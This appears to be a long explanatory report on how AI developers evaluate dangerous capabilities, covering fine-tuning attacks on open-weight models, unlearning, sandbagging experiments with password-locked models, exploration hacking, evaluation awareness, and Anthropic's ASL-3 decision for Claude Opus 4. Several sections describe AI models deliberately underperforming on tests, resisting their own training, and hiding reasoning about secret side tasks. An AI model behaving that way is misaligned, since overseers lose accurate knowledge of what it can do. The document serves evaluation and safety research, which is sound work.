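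The threat model also left out anyone with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and then publishes the new weights. The start-up needn't intend any harm, and someone who can't train models could download the result. Limiting the attacker's budget therefore doesn't limit how capable a model the attacker can use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers consider the whole range of modified versions that others might produce, which is much harder to test for than one attacker with a fixed budget.

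On the other hand, even a model with a perfect score on these tests would not give an attacker a weapon. Guerra stresses that getting information from a model is one small step. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help to novices, and Wallace and colleagues did not observe any novices. Their study is fairly strong evidence that a capable attacker could not quickly have made gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3, but weaker evidence that the retrained model would have been below High.

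### Marginal risk

OpenAI also argued from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. It compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four in biology, but not by much, and no model led on every test. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing what open models could do. In a later version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR 2026, they describe the net new harm as "limited".

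The comparison was uneven, since OpenAI did not retrain the rivals or give them the same tools. This makes the test of the claim about marginal risk more cautious, because retraining could only have raised the best scores an attacker could get from the rivals, which would have reduced gpt-oss's lead. The claim is in doubt only if OpenAI's own retraining missed much of what gpt-oss could do.

OpenAI also compared the models without retraining any of them, and on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. This comparison could mislead, even though it treats the models equally, because models with equal scores may respond differently to retraining. Suppose gpt-oss and a rival both score 40 as released, and retraining lifts gpt-oss to 60 but the rival only to 45. Attackers would then gain 15 points from the release of gpt-oss, which the comparison would not show.

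Marginal risk also depends on timing. When OpenAI began its assessment, it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's tests. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI judged that they had closed the gap. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss was as capable as before and attackers now had access to more capability overall.

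Wallace and colleagues warn that if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the ones already available, a series of small increases can take open models past a threshold that no developer would have crossed in one go. Suppose the danger level on some test is 60, the best open model scores 40, and every developer considers an increase of 3 points acceptable. If each release adds 3 points, the seventh scores 61, even though every developer has followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

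Open models have improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. This task differs from the simulated networks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it is far beyond the cyber abilities that OpenAI measured in 2025.

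The argument from marginal risk still has force. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private, attackers could have used Kimi K2 instead, and everyone else would have lost the benefits of the release. More than 70 companies argued for those benefits in a July 2026 letter, saying that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Marginal risk is a good measure of what one company would achieve by withholding a model, but it doesn't show whether the models already in circulation are dangerous. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the rival models too, and Wallace and colleagues say that they didn't have the capacity.

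### Tampering as a test for closed models

Retraining is also useful for testing models whose weights will stay private. Testing with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so Che and colleagues looked for a more cautious estimate. They borrowed a principle from engineering, where a building must withstand more than its expected load.

They applied eight methods of "unlearning" to a small version of Llama 3. Unlearning is training meant to erase hazardous knowledge, in this case about biology. With checkpoints from different stages of training and one model from earlier research, they had 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that used only prompts and six that altered the model itself.

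The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The most successful unlearning method lowered its score to 26%, about what guessing would produce. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator who tried nothing else might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. In general, Che and colleagues could undo the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training.

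More importantly for closed models, the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. When Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with a private AISI attack that most of the team had not seen, retraining did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A developer could therefore use a short round of retraining to estimate what future jailbreaks might extract, with a reasonable chance that the estimate is too high rather than too low.

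The five exceptions show that this estimate is not a true upper bound. All 65 models also came from the same 8-billion-parameter original, and larger models may behave differently. For a closed model with good monitoring, the estimate may be far too pessimistic, since customers can't retrain the model as they like. The estimate is best used as a safety margin that allows for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

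### Removing knowledge before training

If retraining can restore what a developer has suppressed, an alternative is to prevent the model from learning it in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters removed 8 to 9% of the documents, and they found no loss of ability in other subjects. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

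O'Brien and colleagues doubt that the extra steps would stop anyone. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. Good data may be a bigger obstacle. The researchers who created the dataset used in these attacks reported spending more than $200,000 on it and on related datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But OpenAI's assumed attacker had a seven-figure budget for computation alone and could collect specialist data, so this expense might not stop them either.

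Filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it might if the model could search the web. A second defence, which disrupts the model's handling of such material, prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little in such cases, because a person who can find the right document could read it themselves.

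OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, and had roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. The result could just as naturally mean that halving the data offered little protection. Halving was a much milder step than removing nearly every relevant document, so the result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

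### How developers tested later releases

OpenAI's example did not quickly become normal practice. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices they proposed for such models, and most met none. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, dated August 2026, says its authors knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported this kind of retraining test before release.

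By then there was at least one more example, Inkling, whose weights Thinking Machines published in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) described it as a model for customers to customise rather than a rival to the best closed models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and retrained the model to draw out its worst-case abilities. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

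Thinking Machines treats such a finding as "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, for instance because it handles images and sound or is easy to customise. This fills a gap in the gpt-oss study, which judged a model's added risk by test scores alone. For future models, the company proposes to widen access in stages. Users might first get the model through a monitored service, then retrain it on the company's computers, and receive the weights only if the evidence from earlier stages supports it. Until it releases the weights, the company can still withdraw access. It hasn't yet specified what evidence would justify moving to the next stage.

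The tests also need to cover more kinds of tampering. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on one type of training, whereas *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists many other ways to alter a model, including merging it with another. The tester's skill also matters. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, while independent testers have confirmed only several hundred. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites researchers to estimate how safeguards weaken as an attacker uses more time, data and effort. A developer could use such estimates to see how much its verdict depends on the resources it assumed the attacker had.

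## Sandbagging experiments: when the model itself holds back

A model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, may not score higher with a bigger budget or a better scaffold. In that case, evaluators can't learn much about the model's limits from a plateau in its scores or a long run of failures.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI Security Institute, explains several ways this kind of underperformance could arise. A model might hold back for strategic reasons of its own. A developer might train it to fail safety tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Or training meant to erase a dangerous ability might only hide it. Researchers know of few natural cases, so they study models they have trained to underperform.

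### Hiding an ability behind a password

The standard method comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024). Under the paper's definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so it can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. The ability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

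To create a hidden ability, the researchers trained models on a strong model's answers to questions that included a password and a much weaker model's answers to questions that didn't. The resulting password-locked models seemed weak to anyone without the password, but the researchers could use it to check that the ability was still there. They then tried to recover the ability through further training without the password.

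On programming and mathematics problems, a single good worked solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject that had never been locked recovered little of the hidden performance.

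The locked models recovered less of their hidden ability when the demonstrations were poor. When trained on answers from Llama 7B, they did better than Llama but often stayed far below their hidden level, no matter how many answers they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, the model fell short of its hidden level even with high-quality demonstrations, probably because it couldn't imitate them well.

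They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Evaluators need to be able to recognise a good answer but don't have to write one. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it produced few correct solutions to strengthen.

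Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation methods on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), including putting examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and training on demonstrations. Jang, Falck and colleagues report in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that methods based on further training were generally the most effective in that comparison.

### Can evaluators tell who is sandbagging?

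Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were locked, but the evaluators in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game had to find out which models were sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three honest. A blue team of three or four people investigated them for 160 person-hours without being allowed to train them, then for another 80 with training allowed. The blue team could compare each model with a small one that it knew to be honest.

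The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team was suspicious of all three honest models and recommended releasing only Cedar, which was sandbagging. They also put a 95% probability on sandbagging by Yew, an honest model. Yew was a copy of the small comparison model, padded to look larger, and the team had expected a larger model to do better.

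Reading transcripts and trying different prompts misled the team. Some honest models looked suspicious because of harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. Irrelevant prompts sometimes raised honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'. The team had more success with probes, simple detectors trained to recognise dishonesty from a model's internal activity. These gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but also false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later research in which probes worked differently from model to model and generalised poorly between types of deception.

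Training worked much better. Training on a single correct demonstration of the tested task restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, the other sandbagger, but later analysis showed that it would have exposed Oak too on the hacking exercises where it was holding back. The training raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, although its password raised it by only 13. Training against refusals did not recover any of either sandbagger's hidden performance, and training on a different task did not reliably help with a model that held back selectively.

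Training also improved some honest models, in one case by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less in a dangerous capability test. Suppose that Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier, succeeds at 3 of 100 break-ins, and at 40 after its evaluators train it on one example. The developer's rules now prohibit its release, whether Larch was holding back or has just learned something new. The cause matters mainly for deciding how far to trust Larch in other tests.

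Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tested task to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't detect it. Their evidence comes from one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier practice game, so it can't show how often the method would work.

### When reinforcement learning fails

The demonstrations in the auditing game came from a stronger model. An evaluator without one may have to rely on reinforcement learning, which can't reinforce a model's best approach if the model never tries it. Jang and colleagues use the term "exploration hacking" for cases where a model strategically avoids trying its best approach to influence the outcome of its training.

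Researchers trained, or "locked", versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to underperform when a prompt contained a sign of a safety test. On a programming benchmark, one version passed about 65% of the checks on its code normally and 20% when it saw the sign. Reinforcement learning raised the low score of a weakly locked version to two or three times its starting level, but a strongly locked version's score stayed roughly flat. In an experiment with biology questions and a search tool, the training rewarded accuracy, yet the locked model's accuracy fell when the sign was present and improved as usual when it was absent.

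Training on demonstrations quickly reversed the models' underperformance. Ten steps of training on correct examples raised the biology score in the test setting from 80% to 98%. The programming model took about 100 steps, using examples from a smaller model that the researchers had filtered for quality. Evaluators may therefore be able to train on a weaker model's best work, if that model sometimes succeeds. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that full demonstrations may not be available for the dangerous tasks that matter most.

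The biology experiment imitated OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, which also used reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that OpenAI's worst-case estimate depended on the model's cooperation as well as on the attacker's budget, though it doesn't suggest that gpt-oss resisted.

Jang and colleagues also checked whether leading models without special training would think of resisting. Some reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about how they were being trained. They did so more often when they found this information in their environment than when the researchers gave it to them directly. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models are limited mainly by a lack of inclination to act on such plans, rather than an inability to form them.

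### When a low score can bound the risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the assumptions a developer would have to accept before treating a low score as an upper limit. It distinguishes the danger from human attackers from the danger that a model holds back in testing and performs better in real use. The developer can address the first by comparing its evaluators' skill and labour with the attackers'. For the second, it has to argue either that sandbagging is unlikely or that training would have removed it.

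The argument from training assumes that a model that would hold back in the test also holds back on some of the training tasks, that doing so earns it a worse result in training, and that the training is effective enough to remove the behaviour. Much of the discussion of how this could fail has focused on models that deliberately interfere with their own training, but Redwood Research worries more about "boring failures".

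One is having too few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model holds back on only one task, there is a 50% chance that it falls in the test set, where training never touches it. If the model holds back on two, the chance that both fall in the test set is

5/10 × 4/9 = 22%

With three, it is about 8%. Training thus catches broad underperformance better than narrow underperformance, and an evaluator worried about one particular ability needs training examples of that ability.

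Another failure occurs when people can't demonstrate the model's best strategy. AI agents often work differently from humans. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training an agent to copy the experts could therefore make it perform worse, and its low score would partly reflect the training. Reinforcement learning can help if evaluators can recognise good work, but the best strategy may be hard to find among many possible ones. For some abilities, human graders may not recognise the best strategy.

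Good demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. A model that rarely holds back is also penalised only slightly in training, so the behaviour may survive. Holding back this rarely would hardly affect an average score, but it could matter a lot if one success on any of many tasks would be dangerous.

A developer could instead argue that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging. It could show that the model can't work out how to do it, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or that it does well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones, as expected. Redwood Research adds that sandbagging on a few tasks would produce a noticeable dip in scores, while sandbagging on many would make ordinary training more likely to remove it. This argument is good for familiar abilities but much weaker for new ones, because nobody knows what score to expect. The claim that models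 can't think of sandbagging has also become harder to defend. Redwood Research judged the models of its time to be barely capable of such reasoning, but Jang and colleagues observed it in 2026.

### Do locked models resemble natural sandbaggers?

Greenblatt and colleagues raise the objection that researchers built all of these sandbaggers. Their models follow a simple rule about a password, whereas a natural sandbagger might respond to its circumstances in more complicated ways. They had also trained the strong behaviour into the models shortly before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. To test part of this objection, they trained small models that had the lock from the beginning. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but still not very much.

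The difference could also help evaluators. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons about sandbagging may reveal this in its written reasoning, which their models could not do because the behaviour had been trained in directly. But such a model might also adapt to attempts at elicitation. Redwood Research thinks the mechanism may not matter much, since "stop holding back" is simple to learn in training, and success on several different kinds of sandbagger would be fairly strong evidence. However, the experiments so far aren't very varied. Both sandbaggers in the final auditing game came from the same Llama model, and the main experiments in *Exploration Hacking* all used Qwen3-14B.

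I would put more weight on the failures than on the successes.

Evaluators have no good reason to rely on a method with a real model if it can't undo even a simple artificial lock. A method that passes this test may still fail on a model that sandbags naturally, since that might be harder to overcome. These experiments can also check only whether a method recovers abilities that researchers already know the model has, so they can't rule out an ability that nobody has managed to bring out.

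### Checking Claude Opus 4.6

Developers also have to look for sandbagging in models that nobody has knowingly trained to underperform. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two checks on its dangerous capability tests. For one, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from the final model, two partly trained snapshots and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them for refusals, deliberate mistakes, unhelpfulness and any sign that Opus 4.6 had considered any of these. A researcher reviewed the transcripts it marked as suspicious, and Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

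If the grader catches every case, finding no sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts puts the rate below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If Opus 4.6 had sandbagged on one task in 200, and each task supplied an equal share of the transcripts, the sample would contain about five examples. But the grader can find only what shows in the text, and a transcript with no sign of sandbagging is weaker evidence than it used to be. In a separate test that asked models to carry out a secret side task, Opus 4.6 mentioned the task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

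For the other check, Anthropic looked for abilities that seemed to decline during training. On eight of about 200 tasks, an earlier snapshot clearly outperformed a later one. Refusals explained three of these, and the helpful-only version scored highly on them. Two were AI research tasks on which every snapshot did well, and one was a cyber task affected by a quirk in how the model handled short contexts. Anthropic did not fully understand the declines on the remaining two, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a brief investigation suggested harmless variation.

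Anthropic's capability assessment offers some protection here because it included the scores of every snapshot, so a late decline would not erase an earlier high score. This doesn't help if all the snapshots underperform. Anthropic concedes that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" by checks like these, although it thinks current models would be unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes mentioning it.

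### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It differs from sandbagging because a model can recognise a test and still do its best. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, in which recognising a test and behaving differently because of it often did not go together. Evaluators therefore can't determine how far to correct a model's score from how often it notices a test.

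A model's awareness of being tested is a more obvious problem for tests of how it chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception came partly from this awareness. In a capability test, awareness lowers the score only if the model also has some reason to do badly.

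But the case that a model has no reason to hold back may depend on tests of behaviour. METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, lists among the company's general claims that models trained under its current practices are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own. If models behave better when they recognise a test, that weakens the evidence for this claim, and so also the evidence that they tried their hardest in the capability tests.

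Anthropic investigated this by comparing Opus 4.6's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and then suppressing the difference. This modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. The company suggests an innocent explanation, that noticing an artificial situation may be part of how the model recognises misuse. The experiment revealed no sandbagging on a set of biology research questions, though these were not among the dangerous capability tests that Anthropic's policy requires.

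Anthropic returned to the problem in its Risk Report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates to 14 August 2026. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic says a model might sandbag because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, which could lower its score on a test of deception, or because underperforming could improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct a model to underperform.

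Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts. It also wants evidence that doesn't depend on realism, such as results from monitoring models after release. Monitoring could reveal an ability that the tests missed, but only once people have access to it. Kumari reports that Anthropic is unsure how well its models understand the monitoring.

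## Claude Opus 4: acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Testing may not settle whether a model is dangerous, but the developer still has to decide what to do with it. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which it released under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters to block help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic said at launch that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

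### The burden of proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below this threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

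To clear a model, Anthropic had to make a convincing case that it had identified the main threat models, and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't elicit those skills from a version without refusals, and forecast whether better elicitation would change the results before the next full round of tests. Failing to meet any of these requirements triggered the protections. Anthropic expected that it might be unable, for a substantial period, to rule out the danger from models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

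After moving Opus 4 to ASL-3, Anthropic also had to show that the model didn't need ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. It concluded that Opus 4 was well below that level.

### How close Opus 4 came

In the most direct test, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, and people using Opus 4 averaged 63%. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, averaged 42%.

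Anthropic's threat analysis had concluded that uplift of up to 2.8 times the control group's score was acceptable and that uplift of 5 times would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged this too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

The small size of the groups supports that judgement. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points for both averages. If this is the spread between participants, a rough 95% range for the uplift is 1.8 to 3.6, and the range is wider if the margin is the uncertainty in the averages themselves.

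The upper line had a different problem, which was that no model could have reached an uplift of 5. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4. The trial's results could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but they could hardly have shown that it was over the line. On the other hand, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Several other biology tests were also close to their limits or past them.

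| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |
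| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

The evidence was mixed. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the weapons questions, although Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Deloitte's specialists questioned Opus 4 for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

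The rule left much to Anthropic's judgement, as Sonnet 4's results show. Both of its virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's criteria called for more evaluation. Anthropic noted that the scores were below the level that would rule the ability in, and released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2 protections. It had other evidence for this decision, including the smaller uplift in the trial and Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like its predecessor. But under a strict reading of the burden of proof, Anthropic would have given more weight to the fact that neither score was below 50%.

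Ruling out ASL-4 also depended on an assumption about the attacker. Opus 4 averaged 45% on a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, but scored 81% when only its best answer from 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic used the average because an attacker would have no way to tell which answers were right. In the hacking tests, by contrast, an attacker can run the exploit to see whether it works.

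### Deciding early

Anthropic had begun preparing before it had these results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to put the stronger protections on its next, most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they might be required, and to start finding their faults. It had also learned that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

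OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI called this a precaution and acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had followed its existing policy for models it couldn't clear, while OpenAI chose to apply the High safeguards before it had shown that the model met its definition of High.

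### When precaution is cheaper

Suppose a developer cannot tell whether a new model is dangerous. Safeguards would cost $10 million, including extra computation, lost sales and the time scientists waste on wrongly blocked requests. If the model is harmless, that $10 million is the cost of a false alarm. If the model is dangerous, suppose releasing it without safeguards adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected cost of missing the danger is then $1 billion.

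Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the cost of the safeguards and M the expected cost of a missed danger. If the safeguards work perfectly, they are the cheaper choice when

p × M > F, or p > F / M

Here that is $10 million divided by $1 billion, or 1%. If the safeguards prevent only half of the harm, the figure rises to 2%.

A test therefore has to do much more than show that the model is probably safe. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance of danger at 20% and runs a testing campaign as good as the one in Kaur's example, where finding no harm divides the odds of danger by nine. The probability falls to about 2.7%, and the safeguards are still worth adopting.

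The answer depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. If a dangerous model adds only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of the attack, missing the danger costs $1 million on average, and the $10 million safeguards aren't worth it even if the model is certainly over the threshold. The developer also bears much of the cost of a false alarm, while the public would suffer most of the harm from an attack. A developer that counted only a tenth of that harm would wait until p reached 10% to add the safeguards. This is a good reason to write the rule down before a product is waiting to launch.

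### The same logic as a safety margin

A safety margin builds this reasoning into the threshold, so that the developer doesn't need to estimate p for each model. Suppose that a true score of 60 on some test marks the dangerous level, and that the test's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the developer has no other information about the model, a measured score of 50 leaves about a 5% chance that the true score is above 60. To keep the chance below 1%, the developer has to act at

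60 − 2.33 × 6 ≈ 46

If the developer also expects attackers to gain 8 points from better elicitation after release, it should act at a score of 38. A less accurate test needs a wider margin, so a developer with poor tests has to restrict more models that are harmless.

Anthropic has found margins difficult to measure. An earlier policy required a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in training methods. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. Version 2.2 of the policy required a new check for each fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in elicitation. In that version, Anthropic also asked evaluators to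 leave a margin in case someone stole the model or trained it further.

### The burden on biologists

Biologists with legitimate reasons to study dangerous diseases ask many of the same questions an attacker would. Anthropic accepts that its filters will inevitably block some legitimate work, though it expected this to affect only a narrow range of requests. It exempts vetted users from some of the filters, but these exemptions are for organisations with an established relationship with Anthropic, so they may be little help to a student or a small laboratory.

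In the worked example, counting the burden on scientists would raise F. If it doubled the cost of the safeguards to $20 million, precaution would be worthwhile above a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 1%. That wouldn't change the decision for a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, but it would for one with a 1.5% chance. Anthropic (2026) called the costs of ASL-3 to its own operations reasonable when it explained that year's rewrite of the policy. That assessment doesn't cover the burden on the scientists whose work the protections interrupted.

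### When models pass every test

Precaution was meant to cover a period of uncertainty, but the uncertainty may be permanent. A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported researcher Buck Shlegeris's prediction that arguments that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities would fail within a year. Some tests were already saturated when Opus 4 came out. Even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on the virology questions with images.

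By February 2026, Anthropic was describing biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial it supported had also given ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

The rule works well for saturated tests where safeguards already exist, since a developer without a useful test should keep them on. But the developer then faces the same difficulty at the next level. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known weapons and judged that it did not cross the threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

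For the next version, Mythos 5.1, an outside review by MCNAIR found that most of the case rested on tests run by people, in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement or produce expert-level ideas. Those tests are harder to saturate, but they are slower and depend more on who takes part. Comparing each model with the previous one isn't a good substitute. Anthropic warned in 2025 that gradual changes could hide when a model crosses a threshold, so it did not treat similar scores on the harmless-organism questions as strong evidence against ASL-4.

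### A developer that moves its own line

Anthropic writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has passed, and can change the rules. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect eight days before the launch of Opus 4 and narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. It excluded all sophisticated insiders, whereas the only insiders explicitly excluded before were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On the day of the launch, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company for changing its commitments and pointed out that such policies are voluntary.

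The change didn't affect the biology threshold or the burden of proof, so it doesn't undermine the decision to activate ASL-3. But it made ASL-3 easier to satisfy just before Anthropic had to do so.

Anthropic similarly revised its threshold for novel weapons a year later, on 26 May 2026, two days before it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had set the threshold at a model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, the threshold in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was a model that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. The new wording is stricter about harm, because damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, but more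 lenient about ability, because replacing a world-leading specialist is much harder than giving significant help.

Anthropic thinks that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That sounds a lot like the ability described in version 3.0, though not necessarily at the scale of harm that version required. Under the revised wording, Anthropic could accept this and still place the model below the threshold. The new definition may well describe the danger better, as Anthropic says, and the timing doesn't prove a motive, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the new threshold is better or just more convenient.

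Anthropic responds to this kind of criticism with transparency. It publishes each version with a record of the changes. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request an outside review of its risk reports. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for the August report.

### From a trigger to an argument

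According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of the policy to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In version 2.2, it still promised to restrict deployment and further scaling in that case.

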